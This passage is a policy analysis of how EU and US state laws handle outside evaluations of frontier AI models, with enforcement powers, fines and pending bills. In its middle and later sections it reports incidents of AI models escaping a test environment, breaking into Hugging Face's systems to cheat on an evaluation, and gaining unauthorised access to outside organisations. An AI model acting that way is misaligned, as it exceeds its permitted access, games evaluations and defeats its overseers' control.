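The Commission can require safeguards only if its own evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk. The developer's thresholds play no part in this test, so the Commission can require safeguards even if the company finds that its model is below every tier in its framework. A report by an evaluator the developer hired can persuade the Commission to begin an evaluation, but can't replace one.

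The Act does not attach this condition to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. These are the harshest measures, yet the Act requires only that they be "necessary and appropriate". EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would still expect strong evidence before a recall.

One clause of Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The omission may be a drafting slip, but it means the Commission cannot use that clause to tell a developer to do a proper risk assessment. It has to evaluate the model and then require safeguards, justify a restriction, or fine the developer for breaking Article 55.

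Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph put 3% at more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every violation. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow it at least 21 days to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

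A company that refuses access or hides a test result has plainly broken a rule, so it is easier to fine than one that ran the right tests, recorded its reasons and reached a conclusion that other experts reject. In the second case, the Commission would have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and being wrong about a risk is not in itself negligent.

The Commission and a developer can also settle. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before requesting measures. If the developer offers safeguards there, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies offer remedies to end a case without a finding that they broke the law. A settlement could make a model much safer without resolving whether the developer's original judgment was wrong.

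### Can the Commission act before a release?

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not say this, but it also does not limit evaluations to models on the market. Whether the Commission has this power depends on how far the Act applies to unreleased models.

There are good arguments both for and against the view that the Commission can check a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer could argue that this exclusion covers its unreleased model. But Article 55 covers risks from the "development" of a model as well as its release and use, and under recital 114, developers should evaluate models before first putting them on the market. Developers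 must also tell the Commission about a frontier model while it is still in development. It would be strange if the Commission could not check compliance with any of these requirements until the model's release.

The implementing regulation gives the Commission a more direct power to order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can use this power before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence, on a first look, suggests the developer has infringed the Act.

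The Commission could stop a release here, but only if there is an apparent infringement as well as urgency and danger. It must also hear of the problem in time. Under the Code, the developer's full report may not arrive until the day of release or later, so a warning would have to come from an earlier dialogue with the company, a whistleblower or an evaluator.

The power may also face a legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses of the AI Act, one on the arrangements for evaluations and the other on arrangements and procedural safeguards in cases that may lead to fines. A developer could argue that keeping a model off the market is a new power, which only the EU's legislature can grant. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that an interim measure merely does so sooner. A court's decision is hard to predict.

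 t is hard to predict how a court would decide.

### What the Commission has done so far

In a notice about its new powers, the European Commission said that technical dialogues with developers were its "first tool of choice" and that this would not change in August. It would use formal powers where dialogue was not sufficient.

This approach became harder to defend in July, when two OpenAI models, including its flagship, Sol, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, pointed out that the Commission would get its powers days later, with 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluations. Christoph had already called the AI Office significantly under-resourced and cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising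 general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus now requires "adequate resources" for the Office, without giving a number, and gives it more AI systems to supervise.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. According to *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies.

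The Commission then took a harder tone in public. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

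In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. This is a small sign that it will not accept a company's own account without question and that it is particularly interested in outside testing.

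Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The exclusion for research and development helps the companies if the models were unreleased, but it is harder to invoke for a model that a company already sells.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics in the EU also complained about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. As of early December, there was no public sign of an evaluation under Article 92, a request for measures under Article 93 or a fine. Four months is not long by the Commission's standards. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened a case against X within months, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Frontier models change much faster. OpenAI released Astra to the public in September and a successor in November, before any evaluation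 under the AI Act had become public.

### Making the judgment or correcting it

The Commission can in effect judge for itself whether a model's risk is acceptable. It can decide that the evidence shows a serious systemic risk and that the developer's safeguards are inadequate, regardless of what the developer concluded under its own framework. Neither OpenAI's framework nor the Code gives an outsider that power.

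But the Act does not require the Commission to make this judgment for each model. A developer does not have to wait for approval, and if the Commission does nothing, the developer's decision stands. In effect, the Commission can correct a bad judgment after release, and it has a narrow emergency power to intervene earlier.

The Commission's power to overrule a developer is useful even if it is rarely used. A developer that could lose the EU market, or be fined 3% of its turnover, has good reason to listen when officials raise a concern in a private dialogue. It might add safeguards or delay a release, and the public might never learn why. This depends on developers believing that the Commission would act. They have less reason to believe it while the evaluation unit is small and the recall power unused, though a single order could change their minds.

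A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it keeps the model on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, no order can retrieve the copies people have made. For a model with published weights, the only useful decision is therefore the one made before release, when the Commission's powers are least certain.

### The test case under the Act

Suppose the developer in the test case has signed the Code. It releases the model despite the evaluator's finding about one step in making a biological weapon, and sends its report to the AI Office. An official notices that the developer has not explained why it disagrees with the evaluator.

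The Commission can ask for the explanation and the evaluator's full report under Article 91. If the answers do not settle the matter, the AI Office can consult the Board and repeat the trial under Article 92, using a version of the model without safeguards. The office would probably appoint different experts, because the original evaluator has a recent contract with the developer. A second trial would take weeks at least, plus the time to recruit the experts and obtain access.

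If the new trial confirms the finding, the Commission can conclude that substantial help with one step is a serious concern, even if the developer argues that the other steps remain difficult. It can then require the developer to block that help and to withdraw the model until the help is blocked, though novices may already have had months to use it. The developer can challenge the decision in court, but EU courts usually give the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions.

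The outcome could be different if the evaluator warned the AI Office two weeks before the release. The Commission would then have to consider interim measures, which require it to identify an apparent infringement. That would be fairly easy if the developer had skipped the outside test or hidden the result, but much harder in the kind of dispute described here, where the developer commissioned the test, considered the result and documented its reasons for disagreeing.

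## What does California's SB 53 do with third-party evaluations?

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how far outside evaluators took part in testing a new model, but it doesn't require them to use any. However, large developers must follow their published safety frameworks, so a developer whose framework promises outside tests breaks the law if it skips them. The law gives the state no power to restrict or withdraw a model, whereas the European Commission has that power.

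Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Who is covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

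Most of the duties relevant to outside testing apply only to large developers. A smaller developer has to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but nothing about tests for dangers. Only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules. A startup with billions in investment and little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and face few of the Act's requirements.

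The law covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The list does not include large-scale manipulation, which signatories of the EU Code must examine.

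### The published framework

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. These include defining its thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them, reviewing test results and safeguards when it decides on a release, and using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work.

"Approaches" is a weak word, because the law sets no thresholds of its own and, unlike the EU Code, doesn't require the developer's thresholds to be measurable. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

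A developer could therefore describe its approach by writing that it does not use third parties because its own staff know the model best. One could argue for a stricter reading, since the clause refers to "using third parties" as if every developer did, and the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally. But lawmakers had just removed an audit requirement from the bill, so they probably did not mean this clause to impose a similar one.

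### The transparency report

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer can include all this in its system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

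A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply with SB 53 by saying so, provided its framework didn't promise any. The disclosure still has some value, because a company may be embarrassed to report none when its rivals list several, and customers can draw their own conclusions.

A developer that used an outside evaluator must summarise the evaluator's involvement. The law doesn't require the developer to name the evaluator, attach its report, say how much time and access it had, or mention that it disagreed. The EU's AI Office should learn most of this from a signatory of the Code. But the public is better off under SB 53, which always requires a published summary of the results, while the Code requires one only in some cases.

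Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator can at least ask for it.

Under the law, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so a developer can give evaluators early access without having to publish anything yet.

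### Internal use, false statements and fines

Companies often use a model internally for months before they release it, and some models never reach the public. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The summaries are confidential, although an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish the assessments. The provision doesn't mention outside evaluators, and the Act doesn't authorise the agency to order a test or a safeguard after reading a summary.

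SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. The ban on false statements may be the law's most useful provision for outside testing, because a developer can't claim that an evaluator cleared its model when none did, even though the law doesn't require it to hire one.

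Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue limit, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's AI Act. Multiple violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit would have other drawbacks, but a large developer could easily afford the fine for a single violation.

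SB 53 gives third-party evaluators little protection if they report problems. The law bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections before the final vote, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Holding a developer to its own words

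Before SB 53, a company that broke its safety framework risked only bad press and perhaps questions from its staff. Now it can be fined. In principle, the law could also enforce a developer's promise not to release a model until an outside evaluator agrees that it is below a threshold. The developer would then have voluntarily given up the final decision on release.

Companies rarely promise anything so definite. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for a practice absent from the framework, to 100%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practices on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most frameworks fell well short of what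 the industry had already put in writing.

Promises about third-party testing were especially weak. No company scored above 25% on letting third parties vet its tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% on letting third parties repeat the tests, and both companies could choose whether to do so. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. The Attorney General would probably struggle to prove that a company broke a promise that it "may" do something. Stelling and colleagues noted that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

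The scores measure whether a framework describes a practice, which is weak evidence of whether the practice is any good, and the choice between 25% and 50% was often a matter of judgment. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. But under SB 53 the wording is what matters, because that is what a court would read. The law may even encourage vagueness, because a developer that writes precise commitments is easier to fine than one that writes vague ones.

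In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The model was OpenAI's first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed it couldn't.

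Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked that kind of independence. OpenAI had conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. The company relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI wrote the rule, explained its meaning in the document it published with the model, and then judged whether the model met the condition. It may have been right on all three points. An outside test of the model's independence would have been the obvious way to check that last judgment, but SB 53 didn't require one. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

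### Rewriting the framework

Under SB 53, a large developer can change a framework it finds inconvenient without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification, but the law sets no standard for the justification.

The 30-day deadline is also longer than the EU Code's five business days, so a developer could raise a threshold, release a model under it, and publish the change several weeks later. The Attorney General might argue that the published framework binds the company until it publishes another. That seems the better reading, but the text doesn't settle it.

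Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a rewrite can change. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some situations, including when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close, or when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic can't yet match.

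Anthropic gave other reasons besides the worry that careless rivals would set the pace. The thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. The company also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and security measures at the higher levels that it thought no company could achieve alone.

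It then revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, according to the changelog that Anthropic publishes with it.

On Anthropic's reading, SB 53's conditions did not apply to the February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called it the first such plan from a major AI company. Anthropic described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its "voluntary safety policy", which may go beyond what the law requires. When Anthropic dropped the policy's pause commitment, it published the new text and its reasons the same day. SB 53 would have required no more than this even if the commitment had been in the compliance framework.

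A company that keeps two documents can also put its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and the ones it can most easily keep in the document the state can enforce. The Attorney General could challenge this, because the Act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a voluntary policy may well fit that definition. The ban on misleading statements also covers what a company says about its voluntary policy.

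In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that the law keeps companies from abandoning their transparency commitments "quietly". This fairly describes the law's effect on safety frameworks in general, since a company can still abandon a commitment if it does so publicly and gives a reason.

### How the audits fell out

California came close to enacting a much stricter law in 2024, when the legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to assess a model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to third-party auditing. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models. Under the ban, a court could have found a model's risk unreasonable even if the developer believed the model was safe enough.

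Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, which Wiener also wrote.

The version of SB 53 before the Assembly in mid-2025 still required independent audits starting in 2030. It allowed fines of up to $10 million and set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million. By September, lawmakers had removed the audits, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The committee's analysis explains these changes as a response to opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech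 industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

Losing the audits probably affected threshold judgments less than losing SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk did. The audits would not have begun for more than four years. If auditors had checked compliance, as they usually do, they could have exposed a company that falsely claimed to have run tests, but they would not have decided whether a model's help with a biological weapon was "meaningful".

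### Trust but verify

The experts' report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes the case for it. If lawmakers act too early, the study argues, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people stay exposed to serious dangers. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers lack. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose what they find, and government bodies check their claims.

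Requiring a framework instead of writing specific tests into law is a reasonable way to regulate a technology that changes every few months, because developers can update the framework as the technology changes. A biology test written into a statute in 2025 might be useless by now. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

SB 53 relies far more on trust than on verification. State bodies receive summaries and incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue, but the Act gives none of them the power to test a model or require a developer to submit to a test. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and that SB 53 should not be its final step. They have little reason to be hostile to the Act. One of them, Tino Cuéllar, also co-led the California Report and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office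 of Emergency Services.

In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued against using SB 53 as the model for a federal law. ARI called the law a good first step for transparency, but said that without a systematic check on compliance, the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and would probably enforce the law only in "fairly egregious cases". The California Report supports this concern, stating that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims".

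ARI also objected that a developer could comply with SB 53 while saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks. The law's text supports that objection. But ARI slightly overstates its case when it claims that SB 53 never requires a developer to reduce a danger it has found, because a developer whose framework promises a safeguard has to provide it.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex partly supports both sides. An outside group could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card and spot a possible violation within days, which is how disclosure should work. But the group could not test the model's independence, and it is unclear how the Attorney General could have settled the point without expert help.

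### A hack that nobody had to report

SB 53 worked badly in a harder case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. California officials concluded that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

SB 53 limits what counts as a "critical safety incident." A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawmakers narrowed some of these categories in 2025 to incidents that actually cause harm.

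OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, such as a model breaking through another company's security. These changes would improve the law, but the ones Constantin lists do not include compulsory outside testing, so developers would still be monitoring their own models.

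The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, acted without needing a report under SB 53. His office opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported that he was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. A subpoena can obtain documents that a developer would never publish, so it is a form of verification. But the investigation began only after a break-in that had made headlines, much as ARI had predicted.

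### The test case under SB 53

Even if the developer in the test case is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full, the law did not require the evaluator's trial. The trial took place because the developer wanted it or had promised it in its framework.

The developer must now publish its transparency report, which has to summarise the trial's result if the trial was part of the assessments under its framework. The developer could write that an outside organisation ran one trial, that novices did better on one step with the model's help, and that the model is below the company's threshold. It wouldn't have to add that the evaluator disagrees. It could also leave out the details of the step for reasons of public safety, which would be sensible here.

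If the developer regards the trial as extra research outside its framework, it might omit the result. It would still have to report the extent to which outsiders took part, which might lead readers to ask what those outsiders found.

The evaluator could argue that the report is misleading, a strong argument if the developer wrote that outside experts had "confirmed" its conclusion, but a much weaker one if the developer only omitted the disagreement. The developer would answer that it honestly interpreted the same data differently, and the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith seems to fit that situation well.

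The evaluator could also argue that the developer broke its own framework. If the framework sets the threshold at a certain improvement in novices' success on any critical step, the Attorney General could compare that figure with the trial's result. If the framework refers only to "meaningful" help, the Attorney General would need experts to show that the developer's reading was wrong, and the developer would have its own experts to defend it.

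SB 53 does not delay a model's release while the developer and an outside evaluator disagree. The evaluator can publish its finding if its contract allows, or report it to the Attorney General, though without the protection an employee would have. If the Attorney General sues and wins, the developer pays up to $1 million per violation but can keep selling the model.

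## Do other state laws and bills go further?

Illinois goes further than California's SB 53, and two pending bills would go further than Illinois. New York's RAISE Act goes no further than SB 53, because both only require disclosure. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly outside audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework. A Massachusetts bill would have outside evaluators judge the risk independently and publish any disagreement with the developer. A new California bill would have the state assign evaluators to work inside the companies. The New York, Illinois and Massachusetts measures give outsiders no power to stop a release, and the sponsor of the new California bill hasn't said its evaluators would have that power.

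### New York dropped its audit

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. JD Supra noted at the time that lawmakers had reportedly agreed to change it in January at her request.

The earlier text of the RAISE Act was much stricter than SB 53. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes a yearly audit of a large developer's safety protocols by an independent third party. The developer had to publish a redacted report and send it to the state's homeland security division. The bill the legislature passed also barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

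As with the similar ban in California's SB 1047, this would have affected threshold judgments more than the audit.

The final law includes neither provision. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it omits the audit and lowers the fines. The amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* indicates.

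Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model or audit the framework, so it doesn't need rules on auditor independence or on how to respond to an adverse report.

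According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), the Act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules. California has no equivalent power. The office could use its rules to demand more detailed disclosures, such as how much time outside evaluators had with a model. A rule that brought back the audit would be harder to justify, because the legislature had just removed it.

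In November, the state also announced a research center at Binghamton University that will study and test AI systems independently, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the center their unreleased models, so it may have to test released ones or rely on companies to share the others voluntarily.

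### What Illinois will audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly follows SB 53, including its revenue threshold for large developers and its duty to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in testing. As in California, developers don't have to use outside evaluators.

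The main addition is an annual audit, for which a large developer must hire a third party to check its compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. Since that section requires the developer to follow its own framework, the auditor has to compare what the developer promised with what it did. If a developer promises in its framework to have an outside biology test done before every major release, the auditor should find out whether those tests took place.

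The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these only govern how auditors work. The Act leaves the developer to set the thresholds for how dangerous a model may be. An auditor could criticise a company for ignoring its own threshold for biological weapons, but would have little basis for objecting that the threshold was too high.

One clause in the Illinois law gives some support to a broader reading. It lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires outside audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". The drafters may therefore have expected auditors to look at the quality of the assessment as well as the paperwork. But the clause on the audit itself mentions only compliance, and a cautious auditor would probably check only that.

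The Act entitles auditors to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it doesn't mention access to the model. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and stop them from taking notes or copies. These restrictions may protect secrets, but they would make it harder for an auditor to study a long test record or ask a colleague for a second opinion.

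The developer chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. It is unclear whether a firm that also earns consulting fees from the developer could be its auditor, because the Act doesn't define a financial interest. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that brings in a few specialists might be eligible.

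### What happens after a bad audit

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements, describe any material departure from them, with the rationale for it, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

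Officials therefore normally see only what the public sees. They can request access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in that version too. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit.

The developer doesn't have to accept the auditor's recommendations or reply to them. The Act sets no penalty for an adverse report itself, but it penalises a developer for breaking its own framework. If the auditor finds that the developer skipped a promised test, the Attorney General could use that finding as evidence in a lawsuit. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to get an audit carries the same fines.

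ARI complained that under SB 53 the state would have to rely on press reports and whistleblowers to learn of violations. The Illinois audit addresses part of this complaint, because an auditor with access to internal documents will look for violations every year. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A company is unlikely to keep a separate framework for Illinois, so the audit could expose failures that matter in the other two states.

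The audit comes too late to affect most releases, though. A developer could wait until near the end of 2028 to hire its first auditor, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing the report. In 2026, OpenAI replaced its flagship model after about two months. At that pace, the auditor would often be writing about models the company had already replaced. An audit can improve how a company handles its next model, but it can't settle a dispute about a release that is days away.

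From January 2027, Illinois also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This resembles a licence, but the Act requires the statement to cover only names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

### Massachusetts would ask for a second opinion

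The Massachusetts Senate has passed a stronger measure as Section 164 of an economic development bill. Section 164 would require a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois and a separate independent evaluation of the developer's models. Much of the section comes from an amendment in *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

The developer would first have to publish a risk report, at least every 180 days, on its released models and any more capable ones it uses internally. The report would have to estimate the risk of each type of catastrophe that remains after safeguards, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. That is a higher standard than SB 53's summary of results.

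The developer would then have to engage an outside evaluator within 30 days, and have an evaluation done at least every 120 days regardless. The evaluator would independently assess each catastrophic risk, considering what the models can do, how someone might misuse them and how well the safeguards work. It would also examine whether the models can automate AI research, and whether this makes other risks harder to control.

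Finally, the evaluator would review the developer's risk report and state whether it disagrees with any of the report's claims, including the overall level of risk. The EU's drafters considered making developers record such disagreements, then dropped the idea. Massachusetts would have the evaluator record them, since it has less reason than the developer to play them down.

The evaluator would also publish its own report within 30 days of giving it to the developer, and the developer would have to link to it. The report could be redacted only on the grounds the bill allows for other documents. The evaluator would also have to assess whether the developer had redacted its own risk report appropriately. The bill would give evaluators a much firmer right to publish than the EU Code gives those who test a model before release.

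The Code sets stricter requirements for the testing itself. The Massachusetts text gives evaluators access to the developer's most capable models and lets them ask questions, but it doesn't guarantee computing power, a minimum number of days for testing or a version without safeguards. An evaluator could do much of its assessment from documents. The evaluator would still have to give an opinion on the risk, whereas the Code only requires developers to obtain tests of what a model can do.

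#### Who chooses the evaluator

The developer would choose the evaluator and pay it at market rates unless other funding is available. The evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, almost the same wording as in the EU Code. Before accepting the work, the evaluator would have to certify its independence to the Attorney General and list its funding and any other recent work for the developer. The text doesn't explicitly let the Attorney General reject an evaluator after reading the certificate.

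The state could also influence which evaluator a company picks. Within a year, the Attorney General would have to produce a plan that includes qualification standards, a study of licensing and, if lawmakers provide the money, public or pooled funding. The Attorney General could also rate evaluators on factors such as rigor and their record of finding material risks. A company that picked a badly rated evaluator would invite questions about its choice. However, feedback from developers could count towards the rating, which might make some evaluators reluctant to upset them.

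#### What follows from a bad result

A bad result would be published, but the text has no provision for delaying the release or withdrawing the model. Evaluations are timed by the calendar rather than by model releases, so a new model could be on sale for months before an evaluator reported on it, although an evaluator might come in earlier if the developer used a more capable model internally.

The penalties may also have a gap. Under the bill text published by the Massachusetts Legislature, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The listed violations include failing to publish a required document and breaking the developer's own framework, but not failing to hire an evaluator, whereas Illinois explicitly lists a missing audit. The Massachusetts Attorney General could argue that a company with no evaluation to link to has failed to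 publish something it should have, or could try to close the gap by regulation. Lawmakers would do better to add failing to hire an evaluator to the list.

#### Where the bill stands

The House version of the economic development bill, passed on 8 July by 148 votes to 2, has no rules on frontier AI. The Senate passed its own version on 24 July, with the AI rules attached to a $575.4 million borrowing package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Six negotiators, including Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, have been trying to agree on a single text since 30 July.

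*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the talks were still stuck on 3 December. The bill dies unless both chambers pass a common version by the end of the session on 5 January 2027. The negotiators could drop the AI rules to save the rest of the bill. The Senate version would start the audits and evaluations on 1 January 2027 for existing large developers, so a deal in the last days of the session would probably need new dates.

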